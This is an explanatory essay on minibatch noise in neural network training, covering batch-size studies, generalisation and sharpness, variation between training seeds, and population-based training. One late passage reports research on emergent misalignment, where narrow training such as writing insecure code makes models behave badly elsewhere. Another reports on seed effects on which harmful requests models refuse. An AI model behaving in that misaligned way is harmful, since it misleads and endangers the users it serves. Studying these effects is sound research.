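Noise could favour some solutions and still make little difference to how well networks perform on new data. Researchers have tested this by weakening, strengthening or removing the noise, but nearly all of their experiments change something else as well. In training that repeats a small set of images hundreds of times, noise seems to improve accuracy by a few percentage points, and engineers have achieved the same gain by other means. In training that uses each example only once, the main advantage of small batches seems to be that each step takes less computation.

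### Larger batches and fewer steps

In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) trained six image and speech classifiers, once with batches of 256 examples and once with batches of a tenth of the training data. Every run used the Adam optimiser and continued until the loss stopped improving. Both batch sizes fitted the training data about equally well on most tasks, but the large-batch networks were less accurate on new data in all six cases, by 0.2 to 5.3 percentage points. Stopping earlier would not have helped, because test accuracy did not peak and then decline.

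They blamed the weaker noise, which they thought could no longer knock the network out of sharp minima. But a larger batch also means fewer updates per pass through the data. With 50,000 images, one pass takes 196 updates at a batch size of 256 and only ten at a batch size of 5,000.

The number of updates can matter even without randomness. Xu, Galanti and colleagues (2024), in *SGD vs GD*, give the example of a linear model with more parameters than training examples. Some combinations of its weights have no effect on its output for any training example, so only weight decay changes them, by the same small fraction at each update. If that fraction is 0.001 per cent and there are 50,000 examples, one pass of SGD with a batch size of one makes 50,000 updates and shrinks these combinations by 39 per cent, while one pass of full-batch training makes one update and shrinks them by 0.001 per cent.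 The result is the same if SGD takes the examples in a fixed order.

Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, tried to remove such differences one at a time. One of their tests used ResNet-44, an image classifier, and CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. With batches of 128, the network classified 92.8 per cent of new images correctly. With batches of 4,096, this fell to 86.1 per cent. They then made three changes to the large-batch run, each on top of the last:

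- They multiplied the learning rate by $\sqrt{32}$, or about 5.7, because the batch was 32 times larger. Accuracy rose to 89.3 per cent.
- They changed the batch normalisation, which rescales signals inside the network using averages over the minibatch. Taking these averages over groups of 128 images, as in the small-batch run, raised accuracy to 90.5 per cent.
- They trained for 32 times as many passes, so that both runs had the same number of updates. Accuracy rose to 93.1 per cent.

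With all three changes, large batches did better than small ones on five of six tasks and 0.13 points worse on the sixth. Hoffer and colleagues concluded that networks trained with large batches had generalised worse because they received too few updates, not because of the batch size itself.

This is good evidence about batch size but weaker evidence about noise, because the first change put the noise back. Multiplying $B$ by 32 and $\eta$ by $\sqrt{32}$ leaves the covariance of the noise in one step, $\eta^2 C/B$, unchanged. It also makes the average step 5.7 times longer, but they considered this negligible because the noise in a typical step was far larger than the average movement. They got similar results when they instead multiplied each example's gradient by a random number with a mean of 1, which restores the noise without lengthening the average step. So a large batch did no harm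 when it came with as much noise per step, and as many steps, as a small one, which is what we would expect if noise improves generalisation.

Shallue, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*, ran a much larger study, training 168,160 networks across 35 combinations of architecture, data set and training algorithm. They found no evidence that larger batches harm performance on new data. They think earlier studies disagreed mostly because researchers had tuned the training settings differently at each batch size or had allowed different amounts of computation.

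### The same number of steps at every batch size

Smith, Elsen and De (2020), in *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, designed an experiment to address both criticisms. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 for 9,765 updates at each of eight batch sizes, and searched for the best learning rate at each. They computed batch normalisation over groups of 64 images at every batch size, to keep this source of noise the same. The table gives five of the eight results. Its noise scale uses the learning rate adjusted for momentum.

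| Batch size | Passes through the data | Final training loss | Test accuracy | Noise scale × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 50 | 0.232 | 93.5% | 15.6 |
| 2,048 | 400 | 0.058 | 94.9% | 3.9 |
| 8,192 | 1,600 | 0.017 | 94.6% | 0.5 |
| 16,384 | 3,200 | 0.019 | 92.5% | 2.0 |
| 32,768 | 6,400 | 0.039 | 89.9% | 1.0 |

The network trained with the largest batch fitted the training data better than the one trained with a batch of 2,048, but scored five points lower on new images. Neither a shortage of updates nor a poorly tuned learning rate can explain this. The large-batch runs used every image thousands of times, so they might have trained for too long, but Smith and colleagues found that shorter runs were no better at a batch size of 16,384.

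They concluded that noise improves generalisation. The table supports this for very large batches, but accuracy does not consistently rise with the noise scale. The run with batches of 8,192 had half the noise scale of the run with batches of 32,768, yet its accuracy was nearly five points higher. They would reply that the noise scale is a good guide only while batches are small, because at larger sizes the curvature of the loss limits the learning rate. That is fair, but it means we can't use the table to show how accuracy depends on noise alone.

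In another experiment, they kept the batch size at 64 and varied the length of training from 50 passes to 6,400. As training got longer, the learning rate that gave the lowest training loss fell by a factor of 16, while the one that gave the best test accuracy only halved. When they tuned the learning rates at the start and end of training separately, the best test accuracy came from a higher starting rate and a lower final rate than the ones that minimised training loss. This result fits the idea that noise early in training helps, but it fits the extra loss term from finite steps just as well, because a higher learning rate also means longer steps.

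Smith and colleagues also point out that one of the networks Shallue and colleagues tested, a large classifier trained on the ImageNet photographs, did worse on new data when trained with large batches. Extra regularisation reduced that gap. So the two studies' results differ less than their conclusions suggest. Image classifiers that are trained on the same data many times can use much larger batches than usual without harm, but very large batches sometimes reduce accuracy even after careful tuning.

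### Turning the noise up

Strengthening the noise avoids some of these problems. Mori and Ueda used their weighted pair of minibatches to strengthen it without changing the batch size or learning rate, and trained three image classifiers until the training loss fell below a fixed value. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training reached its best accuracy, 88.05 per cent, with batches of 100. Training with batches of 5,000 and $\alpha = 10$, which multiplies the noise variance by 181, reached 88.26 per cent. The other two classifiers also did slightly better with batches of 5,000 and added noise than with ordinary training at its best batch size.

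These differences are about as large as the variation between repeated runs, so we can safely conclude only that the added noise made up for the large batch. A more moderate combination, batches of 300 with $\alpha = 2$, gave a clearer gain, raising accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 88.77 per cent. Mori and Ueda suggest that their method does better than using a small batch because noise from a few examples is far from Gaussian, and a few unusual examples can have too much influence on a step, but they leave the theory open.

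They trained with Adam, so increasing the noise also shortened the average step. Adam divides each parameter's step by the recent root mean square of its gradient, which grows with noise. If a parameter's gradient has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, its root mean square is $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.7. Multiplying the noise variance by five raises this to $\sqrt{11}$, or about 3.3, which roughly halves the average step. At a fixed batch size, runs with more noise also needed more updates to reach the target loss. The gain in accuracy could therefore come partly from shorter steps or longer training.

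Sclocchi and colleagues varied the noise by changing the learning rate at a fixed batch size. They also varied a factor that multiplies the network's output. When this factor is large, tiny changes in the weights are enough to fit the data, and the network keeps almost the same internal features it started with. When it is small, the network has to learn new features.

When networks learned features, the noise level that gave the lowest test error rose and fell with the highest level at which training still worked. When features barely changed, the results depended on the network and the amount of data. A convolutional network trained on 1,024 images to separate animals from other objects made more errors as the noise increased. With larger training sets, accuracy fell at first as the noise increased and then recovered. The noise level at which it began to recover was roughly inversely proportional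 to the square root of the number of examples, so four times as much data roughly halved it.

This may explain some of the conflict between earlier studies. Researchers who each test one network on one amount of data could find that noise helps, harms or has no effect, and all be correct. It also suggests that we should not expect the size of noise's effect to be the same everywhere, even within image classification.

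### Training with no noise at all

In *Stochastic Training Is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021), Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues tried to match SGD without minibatch noise. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, first with ordinary SGD and batches of 128, then with all 50,000 images in every update. The full-batch network did far worse at first, and they improved it step by step.

| Training | Updates | Accuracy on new images |
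|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Trained for longer, with a new learning rate schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| Gradient clipping added | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| Gradient penalty added, learning rate doubled | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| Penalty computed on smaller groups of images | 3,000 | 95.68% |

Gradient clipping shortens any gradient that exceeds a set length but keeps its direction, so that one steep region of the loss cannot cause a very large change in the network's weights. Full-batch training needed clipping because its loss repeatedly spiked and recovered.

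With clipping, the full-batch run reached about the same training loss as SGD. More than 18 points of the initial 20-point gap disappeared once the full-batch network had enough updates and could take them without becoming unstable. Most of the gap was therefore a failure to fit the training data and had little to do with generalisation. That leaves fewer than two points that could come from minibatches influencing which solution the network finds.

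The gradient penalty closed this remaining gap. Geiping and colleagues divided the images into $K$ fixed groups and added to the loss

$$\frac{\eta}{4K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\|g_k\|^2,$$

where $g_k$ is the gradient on group $k$. This comes from the same theory as the extra loss term for finite steps. The average of the squared gradients equals the square of the average gradient plus the variance between groups. For the four example gradients used earlier (3, 1, −1 and 1), with one example per group, the average square is 3, which is the squared mean of 1 plus the variance of 2. So the researchers took the noise out of the updates but added a penalty on the variance that the noise would have had.

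Adding the penalty to ordinary SGD raised accuracy only from 95.70 to 95.81 per cent, well within the variation between runs. We would expect this if SGD already has a similar penalty built in.

In the experiments so far, the training program still flipped and cropped the images at random. To remove this randomness, the researchers made ten altered copies of each image in advance and trained on this fixed set of 500,000. With nothing random after the initial parameters, full-batch training reached 95.11 per cent accuracy, and SGD reached 95.20 per cent on the same images. Without altered copies, full-batch training reached 89.17 per cent, while SGD reached 84.32 per cent with its usual settings and 90.07 per cent after more tuning.

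The same recipe did slightly better than SGD on three of four other image classifiers. On the fourth, VGG-16, it needed one small adjustment and did about half a point worse. These results all come from one small data set, but they are enough to refute the claim that networks need noise to generalise well.

Noise may still help a network generalise in an ordinary run, even if a network can generalise well without it. The experiment would be stronger evidence against noise if it had held everything else fixed, but SGD took 39 times as many updates as the full-batch runs. Giving full-batch training the same 117,000 updates would have taken 390 times as many passes through the data as SGD made.

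In the same work, SGD reached 95.25 per cent accuracy when it used the same minibatches in the same order on every pass, and 95.70 per cent when it did not. The researchers traced most of that difference to batch normalisation. In a version of the network without it, the figures were 94.44 and 94.55 per cent. So it seems to matter that successive steps use different examples, but it hardly matters whether the order of the data is unpredictable.

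They also found that adding simple random noise to unmodified full-batch training did not replace minibatch noise. One kind lowered accuracy from 75.4 to 61.4 per cent, and another raised it to 79.3, still well below SGD. Hoffer and colleagues found that dropout and label noise did not help their large-batch runs. They thought this was because such noise disturbs the parameters in different directions from minibatch noise.

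### From noise to flatness to generalisation

Keskar and colleagues thought that noise leads to flat minima and that flat minima generalise better. They measured sharpness by searching a small box around the final parameters for the point with the highest loss. Each parameter $x_i$ could move by up to $\epsilon(|x_i| + 1)$, and the sharpness was the rise in loss as a percentage of one plus the original loss. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, the large-batch minima were between 9 and 223 times as sharp as the small-batch ones.

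As Hoffer and colleagues note, Laurent Dinh and colleagues objected in 2017 that rescaling a network's weights can change the curvature without changing the loss. The box measure has the same weakness, as the earlier network shows. That network multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$, and its loss is $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$. At $a = b = 1$, each parameter can move by 0.002, so $ab$ can rise to about 1.004 and the sharpness is 0.0008. At $a = 100$ and $b = 0.01$, $a$ can move by 0.101 and $b$ by 0.00101, so $ab$ can rise to about 1.102 and the sharpness is 0.52. The second setting is 650 times as sharp as the first, although both compute the same function.

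The evidence conflicts on whether sharpness is a useful predictor of generalisation among networks that people actually train. Geiping and colleagues cite a 2019 comparison by Yiding Jiang and colleagues in which flatness measures looked like the most promising predictors. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) found that sharpness did not correlate well with generalisation. They used measures that rescaling does not affect and tested mostly transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Sharpness correlated instead with training settings such as the learning rate, and those settings were associated with better generalisation in some cases and worse in others. In several cases, sharper networks did better on data that differed from the training data.

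Sharpness and generalisation also did not always change together when researchers altered the training procedure. Keskar and colleagues tried to improve their large-batch networks by altering the training images and by training on inputs designed to mislead the network. In preliminary results, the gap on new data shrank, but the minima were still relatively sharp. In the full-batch experiments, by contrast, clipping and the gradient penalty produced flatter minima and more accurate networks without noise.

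I think there is reasonably good evidence that noise leads to flatness in small image classifiers, though flatness can also arise in other ways. The evidence that flatness improves generalisation is much weaker.

### Networks that fit by luck

Perhaps most networks that fit the training data generalise fairly well, however we find them. Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* by finding networks without using gradients. One of their methods draws all the parameters at random until the network classifies every training example correctly. On small training sets, networks found this way did about as well on new data as networks trained with SGD.

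The method only works when there are few examples. If a random network had an even chance of getting each example right, independently of the others, about one network in a thousand would fit ten examples, and about one in $10^{30}$ would fit a hundred. So we can't tell from this result whether a random network that fitted all of CIFAR-10 would generalise as well as one trained with SGD.

Random guessing is also more likely to find a flat region with low loss than a sharp one because, other things being equal, the flat region takes up more of the parameter space. The experiment shows that small networks can generalise from few examples without noise or gradients, but flatness, or something related to it, could still help explain why.

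The batch-size table above gives an idea of how much of a network's accuracy noise might explain on larger data sets. The network trained with batches of 32,768 fitted the data well and classified 89.9 per cent of new images correctly, compared with 94.9 per cent for the network trained with batches of 2,048. Both did far better than the ten per cent expected from guessing, which supports the view that low-loss networks usually generalise. But the error rate was about twice as high with the larger batch, 10.1 per cent instead of 5.1, which is a large enough difference to matter in practice.

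### When most data are seen once

Developers of large language models often have so much text that they train on most of it only once or a few times. If every example is new, there is no fixed training set to overfit and no full-batch gradient to compute, so a larger batch can reduce the noise but not remove it.

Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Implicit Bias*, compared this kind of training with training that repeats its data. They used GPT-2-small, a language model with 124 million parameters, and two image classifiers. They trained each network at different batch sizes, both on fresh data and on repeated passes through a small subset, and compared the runs after equal numbers of updates. The language model's subset had about 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words). For one of the classifiers, they approximated fresh data with ten passes through randomly altered images.

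When the training data repeated, the larger batches were ahead at first but levelled off at a higher loss than the smaller, noisier batches. The larger batches stayed ahead when the data were fresh. This held for the language model and both classifiers.

Noise might still have led the networks to a different kind of solution, even if it was a worse one. To test this, Vyas and colleagues trained the language model with batches of 64 text sequences for 2,880 updates and then switched to batches of 512. The loss dropped quickly and then followed almost the same curve as a run that had used batches of 512 from the beginning, but with a delay. When they switched from large batches to small ones instead, the loss rose to follow the curve of the noisier, small-batch training.

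They also compared the predictions of networks that had the same loss. They measured the distance between two networks as half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities the networks give to each possible answer. If one network gives two answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the distance is 0.1. After the switch to large batches, the network's distance from one that had always used large batches was about the same as the distance between two networks that had always used large batches but had different starting parameters.

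The researchers call the route that all these runs share the "golden path". On this view, noise makes a network wander around the path and slows its progress, but does not send it down a different one. This counts against the idea that noise selects certain solutions, at least in single-pass training, because we would then expect the early noisy phase to have a lasting effect on the predictions, and on average there was no sign of one. The parameters might still differ between runs, and the researchers do not claim that the runs follow the same path through parameter space.

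They found that weight decay, a form of regularisation, could still improve results when the network never saw the same example twice. Noise could also have helped, so the result is not trivial.

This comparison can't separate the effect of less noise from the effect of more data, a limitation that is hard to avoid in single-pass training. When every batch is fresh data, a larger batch means more data for the same number of updates. After 4,800 updates, a run with batches of 512 has trained on about 5 billion tokens, while a run with batches of 64 has trained on about 630 million.

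The question is different when the amount of text is fixed, because small batches then allow many more updates. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (July 2025) reports that small batches, even batches of one, do at least as well as larger ones. They also make training less sensitive to the choice of optimiser and settings, and plain SGD becomes competitive. The paper contrasts its result for small batches with an earlier claim that very small batches do worse than medium-sized ones when the optimiser is Adam.

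These results are compatible with the golden path hypothesis. A smaller batch makes each step less accurate, but the network may get just as far if it takes eight times as many steps on the same text. Good results with small batches are therefore not evidence that noise improves the solution. Vyas and colleagues recommend choosing the batch size in single-pass training by weighing the computation required against the harm done by noise.

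Training on the same text a few times falls between the two cases. In the experiments with repeated data, the loss followed the fresh-data curve for most of the run, and the advantage of noise appeared only when the large-batch runs levelled off. This suggests that a few repetitions make little difference and that noise starts to help once the network has seen the same text many times. But the 8-billion-parameter model mentioned at the beginning has about 65 times as many parameters as the language model in those experiments, and repetition may well start to hurt a larger model after fewer passes.

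## How much of a trained network is decided by the luck of the run?

Even where noise has little effect on networks' average performance, it may determine which of many possible networks a run produces. One way to test this is to train a network partway, copy it, and finish training the copies on different random data orders. If the copies end up alike, the outcome was already determined when the network was copied.

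### Copying a partly trained network

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, used this design on five image classifiers. The copies saw the images in different orders and with different random alterations. After training, the researchers took the final parameters of two copies, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, and tested 30 networks on the straight line between them,

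$$\alpha\theta_1 + (1-\alpha)\theta_2, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

The barrier is the highest error on this line minus the average error of the two copies. If the copies misclassify 8 and 10 per cent of images and the worst network between them misclassifies 60 per cent, the barrier is 51 points. Frankle and colleagues treated a barrier below 2 points as zero and called such copies linearly mode connected, meaning they lie in the same low region of the loss. The table shows the earliest split after which the copies still ended in the same region, judged by error on test images.

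| Network | Images | Copies stay connected if the split comes after |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Handwritten digits | 0% of training |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

When the split came at the very start, the four larger networks had barriers so high that networks midway between the two trained copies did no better than guessing. The two ImageNet networks looked less stable when the researchers measured error on the training images instead. ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any split they tried.

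A later split also leaves the copies less time to move apart. To check whether this explained the result, Frankle and colleagues trained copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 for a full-length run after the split, restarting the learning rate schedule. The barriers were the same as before, so the result depended on the state of the network at the split.

### Changing a single weight

The copies separate early because training is very sensitive at that stage, and they can separate even when both see the same minibatches. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, copied a network, altered one copy slightly, and trained both on identical minibatches. With ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, changing one weight at the start produced a barrier between the copies. The same changes made 0.5 per cent of the way through training had much less effect. Halfway through, a change had to be about a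 tenth as large as the initial weights to produce a barrier.

This fits the earlier one-weight experiment by Summers and Dinneen, who also found that longer training did not remove the variation between runs, which was similar after 50 passes through the data and after 2,000.

The strength of the noise still makes some difference. In Kwok and colleagues' experiments, larger batches and a slower learning-rate warm-up made training more stable, while weight decay and the Adam optimiser made it less stable. No combination they tried removed the barriers caused by changes at the start of training.

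Two networks can compute the same function and still have a barrier between them. The earlier network that multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$ computes the same function at $a = b = 1$ and at $a = b = -1$, but halfway between them both weights are zero and the loss is ½. In larger networks, reordering the neurons in a layer similarly changes the parameters but not the function. Kwok and colleagues therefore used an algorithm to match up the neurons of the two copies, but the barriers did not shrink. A better algorithm might still find a match, but they think this unlikely because the same method does reduce barriers between networks with different starting parameters, and because the copies' internal representations also differed.

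Fine-tuning, which trains an already trained network further on a narrower task, is usually much more stable than training from random parameters. But more pretraining (the first, general stage of training) does not always make fine-tuning more stable. For BERT, a 2018 language model, barriers on two language tasks were highest when fine-tuning started from the most pretrained version.

### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

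Networks in separate regions can still be equally accurate. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* describes 60,000 runs of one CIFAR-10 classifier that differed only in their seeds. Average accuracy on the 10,000 test images was 94.42 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.149 points, and the best run scored 1.4 points higher than the worst.

Almost none of this spread reflected real differences in quality. Suppose that a network's mistake on one image tells us nothing about its mistakes on others. If a fraction $\varepsilon_i$ of runs misclassify image $i$, and there are $n$ images, the variance of the error rate between runs is then

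$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i).$$

For this classifier, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.145 points. Only variation beyond that can come from some networks being better than others, and it amounts to $\sqrt{0.149^2 - 0.145^2}$, or about 0.03 points. As a further check, the quarter of runs that did best on one half of the test images beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points.

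Different runs reach similar overall accuracy but make different mistakes. About 36 per cent of runs classified one image correctly, and 61 per cent classified another correctly. Both were right in 21.8 per cent of runs, close to the 22.0 per cent expected if the errors were independent.

These networks had trained for 64 passes. After only four, real accuracy still had a standard deviation of about half a point. Doubling the learning rate from its best value also multiplied the variance in real accuracy by about five. This resembles the 1957 fly experiment, although a higher learning rate changes more than the noise.

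Real accuracy varied much more when the larger version of BERT was fine-tuned on a paraphrase task. Its standard deviation was about 2 points, ten times that of the smaller version. Real accuracy also varied much more on data unlike the training data. The accuracy of a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs varied by 0.03 points on ordinary photographs and by 0.26 on sketches.

### What the ordinary test does not measure

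The variation can be far greater when the new data are chosen to expose a shortcut. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 networks scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on ordinary sentence pairs. The researchers then tested them on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", in which the second sentence has the same words as the first but does not follow from it. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0 to 66 per cent, where guessing would give 50.

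The networks that scored near zero had learned to label one sentence as following from another whenever it reuses the other's words. This shortcut usually works on ordinary sentence pairs, so the ordinary test barely distinguishes networks that rely on it from networks that also use grammar. McCoy and colleagues think the loss probably has many low points where training is equally likely to end.

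In this case, the barriers do correspond to behaviour. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes how Juneja and colleagues grouped the same 100 networks by whether barriers separated them. They got essentially the same two groups as when they sorted the networks by their use of the shortcut.

All 100 models began from the same pretrained BERT and differed only in the order of the examples and the initial weights of a small added classifier. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared whole pretraining runs instead, with ten seeds for each of five language models of 14 to 410 million parameters. Accuracy, the linguistic information in the internal representations and the timing of the main phases of learning were all similar across seeds. The exceptions were two of the largest models, which had loss spikes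 during training and ended up less accurate.

The models agreed less on individual answers. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and found values of about 0.5. If two models would agree on a quarter of the questions by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means they agree on 62.5 per cent.

### Initial parameters or data order?

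McCoy and colleagues and the PolyPythias team changed the initial parameters and the data order together, so we cannot tell from their results which mattered more. Studies that varied the two separately have produced conflicting results. According to *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, one group found that fixing the initial parameters made predictions more alike while fixing the data order had no effect, and another found that the data order had the larger effect.

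*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) suggests why. The study examined which harmful requests a language model refuses. The researchers took one-billion-parameter models, pretrained on 25 different data sets with three seeds each, and gave each model the same safety training twice, once in each of two data orders, to produce 150 models. They measured how often each one refused each of about 3,200 requests, then correlated these rates between pairs of models.

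| What the two models share | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same pretraining data, but different seeds | 0.811 |
| Neither the run nor the data | 0.779 |

Which requests a model refuses therefore depends much more on its particular pretraining run than on its pretraining data. However, the choice of data accounted for about 49 per cent of the variation in how often models refused overall, and the pretraining run for 32 per cent, though both estimates are very uncertain.

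Chang and colleagues then pretrained new models that shared only the initial parameters or only the data order with an existing one. The correlation was 0.822 in each case, compared with 0.823 for models that shared neither. Repeating a run with the same initial parameters and data order raised it only to 0.844, apparently because small differences in the processors' arithmetic were enough to make the runs diverge. These reruns used only one of the 25 data sets.

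If training magnifies any early difference, it may be a mistake to ask what share of the outcome belongs to each factor, such as the initial parameters or the data order. Suppose we toss two coins and award a prize if they match. Each coin matters, but fixing one leaves the chance of a prize at one half. Initial parameters and data order may combine in a similar way while training is unstable. When training is more stable, the initial parameters can matter more by themselves. LeNet reached the same region from given initial parameters whatever the data order, and *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* cites a study in which data order mattered less than the initial parameters when the learning rate was below its best value.

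### Reasoning and reinforcement learning

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter language model to reason step by step in Greek, three times with different random seeds. The results varied more between seeds than after any change the researchers made to the data or the training recipe. Depending on the seed, between 3 and 41 per cent of answers lacked the requested final line. Yet all three models always reasoned in Greek, and their reasoning averaged between 132 and 152 words.

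Small tests exaggerate the differences between runs, as they did for the image classifier. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that three seeds of a much smaller model scored from 38.3 to 45.0 per cent on one mathematics contest, but only from 37.1 to 39.2 per cent when averaged over four contests.

Reinforcement learning adds another source of chance. The model attempts a task, and training makes the successful attempts more likely, so random differences between attempts change what the model learns from next. *Why2Speak* (2026) compares two training objectives by how much a model's behaviour depends on its stated reasoning. With three seeds, one objective gave values of 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110, and the other gave 0.080, 0.110 and 0.063. The averages differ by about 0.06, but the first objective's results span 0.18. With only one run of each,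 either objective could have looked better.

The number of runs needed for a reliable comparison grows quickly as the difference between the methods gets smaller. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between seeds and $\delta$ is the difference to detect, the figures in *What Broke & Why* (2026) correspond to about $16(\sigma/\delta)^2$ runs of each method. With the standard deviation of 5 points measured there, detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 runs of each method, and detecting a gain of 2 points takes about 100.

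Reinforcement learning results sometimes vary less between runs. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), a study of models that write code, the standard deviation across three seeds was below 0.5 points for a model with 32 billion parameters and between 0.7 and 1 point for one with 7 billion. However, three seeds give only a rough estimate. Using only a few seeds can understate the variation, according to *CRAX* (2026), which used 20 seeds on each of eight simulated control tasks. Its 95 per cent confidence interval extended about 40 per cent either side of the average score with three seeds, and 22 per cent with five.

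### Which traits behave as if they were neutral?

Runs with different seeds look rather like replicate populations. The closest equivalent to a neutral variant is a difference between networks that leaves the training loss unchanged.

The word-overlap shortcut is the best candidate here. It varied enormously between networks that did almost equally well on the ordinary test, though equal test accuracy is not quite the same as equal training loss. The choice of which harmful requests to refuse is a weaker candidate, because a correlation between refusal rates does not show whether the models fitted their training data equally well.

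A trait that varies between seeds is not necessarily neutral with respect to the loss, because some runs may fit the training data better than others. In emergent misalignment, for example, training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found this effect consistently across seeds in only two of 12 open models. But *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that trying different learning schedules on one narrow task produced no strong examples of runs that behaved better without a higher training loss.

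Convergence is also hard to interpret, because runs that start from the same pretrained weights may agree simply because they inherited the same trait. Chang and colleagues' correlation of 0.984 shows how strong this effect can be. Biologists have a similar problem when related species share a feature that they may have inherited from a common ancestor. The similar learning phases in PolyPythias are better evidence that the task or architecture produces a trait, because those models started with different random parameters.

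The timing also differs from that of genetic drift. Suppose we copy a population in which an allele has a frequency of 0.5, and each generation draws 20 gametes. After ten generations, the allele's frequency varies across copies with a standard deviation of about 0.32, whether we made the copies early or late in the population's history. Copies of ResNet-20, by contrast, end in the same region if they split after the first 3 per cent of training. The choice of region is more like a founder effect, because it happens by chance early on and later training does not undo it.

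Smaller differences can still build up within a region. Kwok and colleagues found that even copies with no barrier between them had somewhat different internal representations, probably because connected networks can give different answers to individual examples. We can't tell from finished runs whether a trait was settled early or kept changing. To test this for the word-overlap shortcut, an experimenter could copy BERT at several points during fine-tuning, continue training the copies with new data orders, and see how late the order can still affect whether the network relies on the shortcut.

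## Where does chance act in population-based training?

Unlike a single run of SGD, population-based training (PBT) has a literal population of networks and meets Lewontin's conditions for selection, so we can ask which of its random events count as drift and calculate what drift alone would do.

### The algorithm and its results

Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, introduced PBT as a way to choose hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that engineers normally fix before training. One common version works as follows:

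1. Create a population of networks, each with random initial parameters and its own randomly drawn hyperparameters.
2. Train each network separately for a set number of gradient steps.
3. Evaluate each network on the measure that matters to the engineer, such as its score in a game or its accuracy on held-out examples.
4. Rank the networks. Each network in the bottom 20 per cent discards its own parameters and hyperparameters and copies those of a network picked at random from the top 20 per cent.
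5. Multiply each copied hyperparameter by either 0.8 or 1.2, at random, and go back to step 2.

The other 80 per cent continue unchanged. Because the hyperparameters change during training, the best network at the end has been trained with a schedule of settings rather than one fixed set.

Jaderberg and colleagues compared PBT with random search, which trains the same number of networks with randomly chosen settings and keeps the best. On 15 three-dimensional navigation and memory tasks, the best agent averaged 93 per cent of human performance with random search and 106 per cent with PBT. The score rose from 147 to 181 per cent on four Atari games, and from 36 to 39 per cent on a set of StarCraft II exercises. The gain was small in English-to-German translation, where PBT was compared with a heavily tuned schedule. The BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, rose from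 22.30 to 22.65.

They also drew family trees for two of their runs, one on an Atari game and one on image generation. In both, every network in the final population descended from the same initial network. This doesn't show that the ancestor was the best of the original population.

### Four sources of chance

Chance enters the algorithm in several places, and the effects are different.

| Source of chance | What it affects | Role |
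|---|---|---|
| Gradient noise, and in reinforcement learning the agent's random experiences | The parameters of each network | Variation |
| Evaluation on a limited number of games or examples | The ranking | Error in selection |
| Choice of which top network to copy | Which good network gets an extra copy | Indiscriminate sampling |
| Perturbation of the hyperparameters | The settings of the new copy | Variation |

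Gradient noise is more like mutation in population-based training (PBT) than in a single run, because PBT evaluates the networks thousands of steps later and copies the parameters of those that did well.

The choice of which top network to copy is the clearest case of drift on Millstein's account, because the differences between first and fourth place affect which networks reach the top group but not which of those networks gets copied.

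Perturbing a hyperparameter by factors of 0.8 and 1.2 will typically shrink it even if it makes no difference to performance. The factors average to 1, but applying one of each multiplies the setting by 0.96. When all the networks perform equally well, a fifth of them are new copies in each round, so a line of descent undergoes about 40 perturbations in 200 rounds. Its learning rate would typically fall to about 44 per cent of its initial value ($0.96^{20}$) without any selection. Jaderberg and colleagues avoided this in their image-generation runs by using factors of 0.5 and 2, whose product is 1. When PBT with factors of 0.8 and 1.2 lowers the learning rate slightly, we should not assume that lower rates performed better.

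### Lucky scores

Jaderberg and colleagues scored game-playing agents by their rewards in their last ten episodes, or plays of the game. If an agent's reward varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 100, the average of ten episodes has a standard deviation of about 32. If the agents' true averages differ with a standard deviation of 20, most of the spread in the scores comes from chance.

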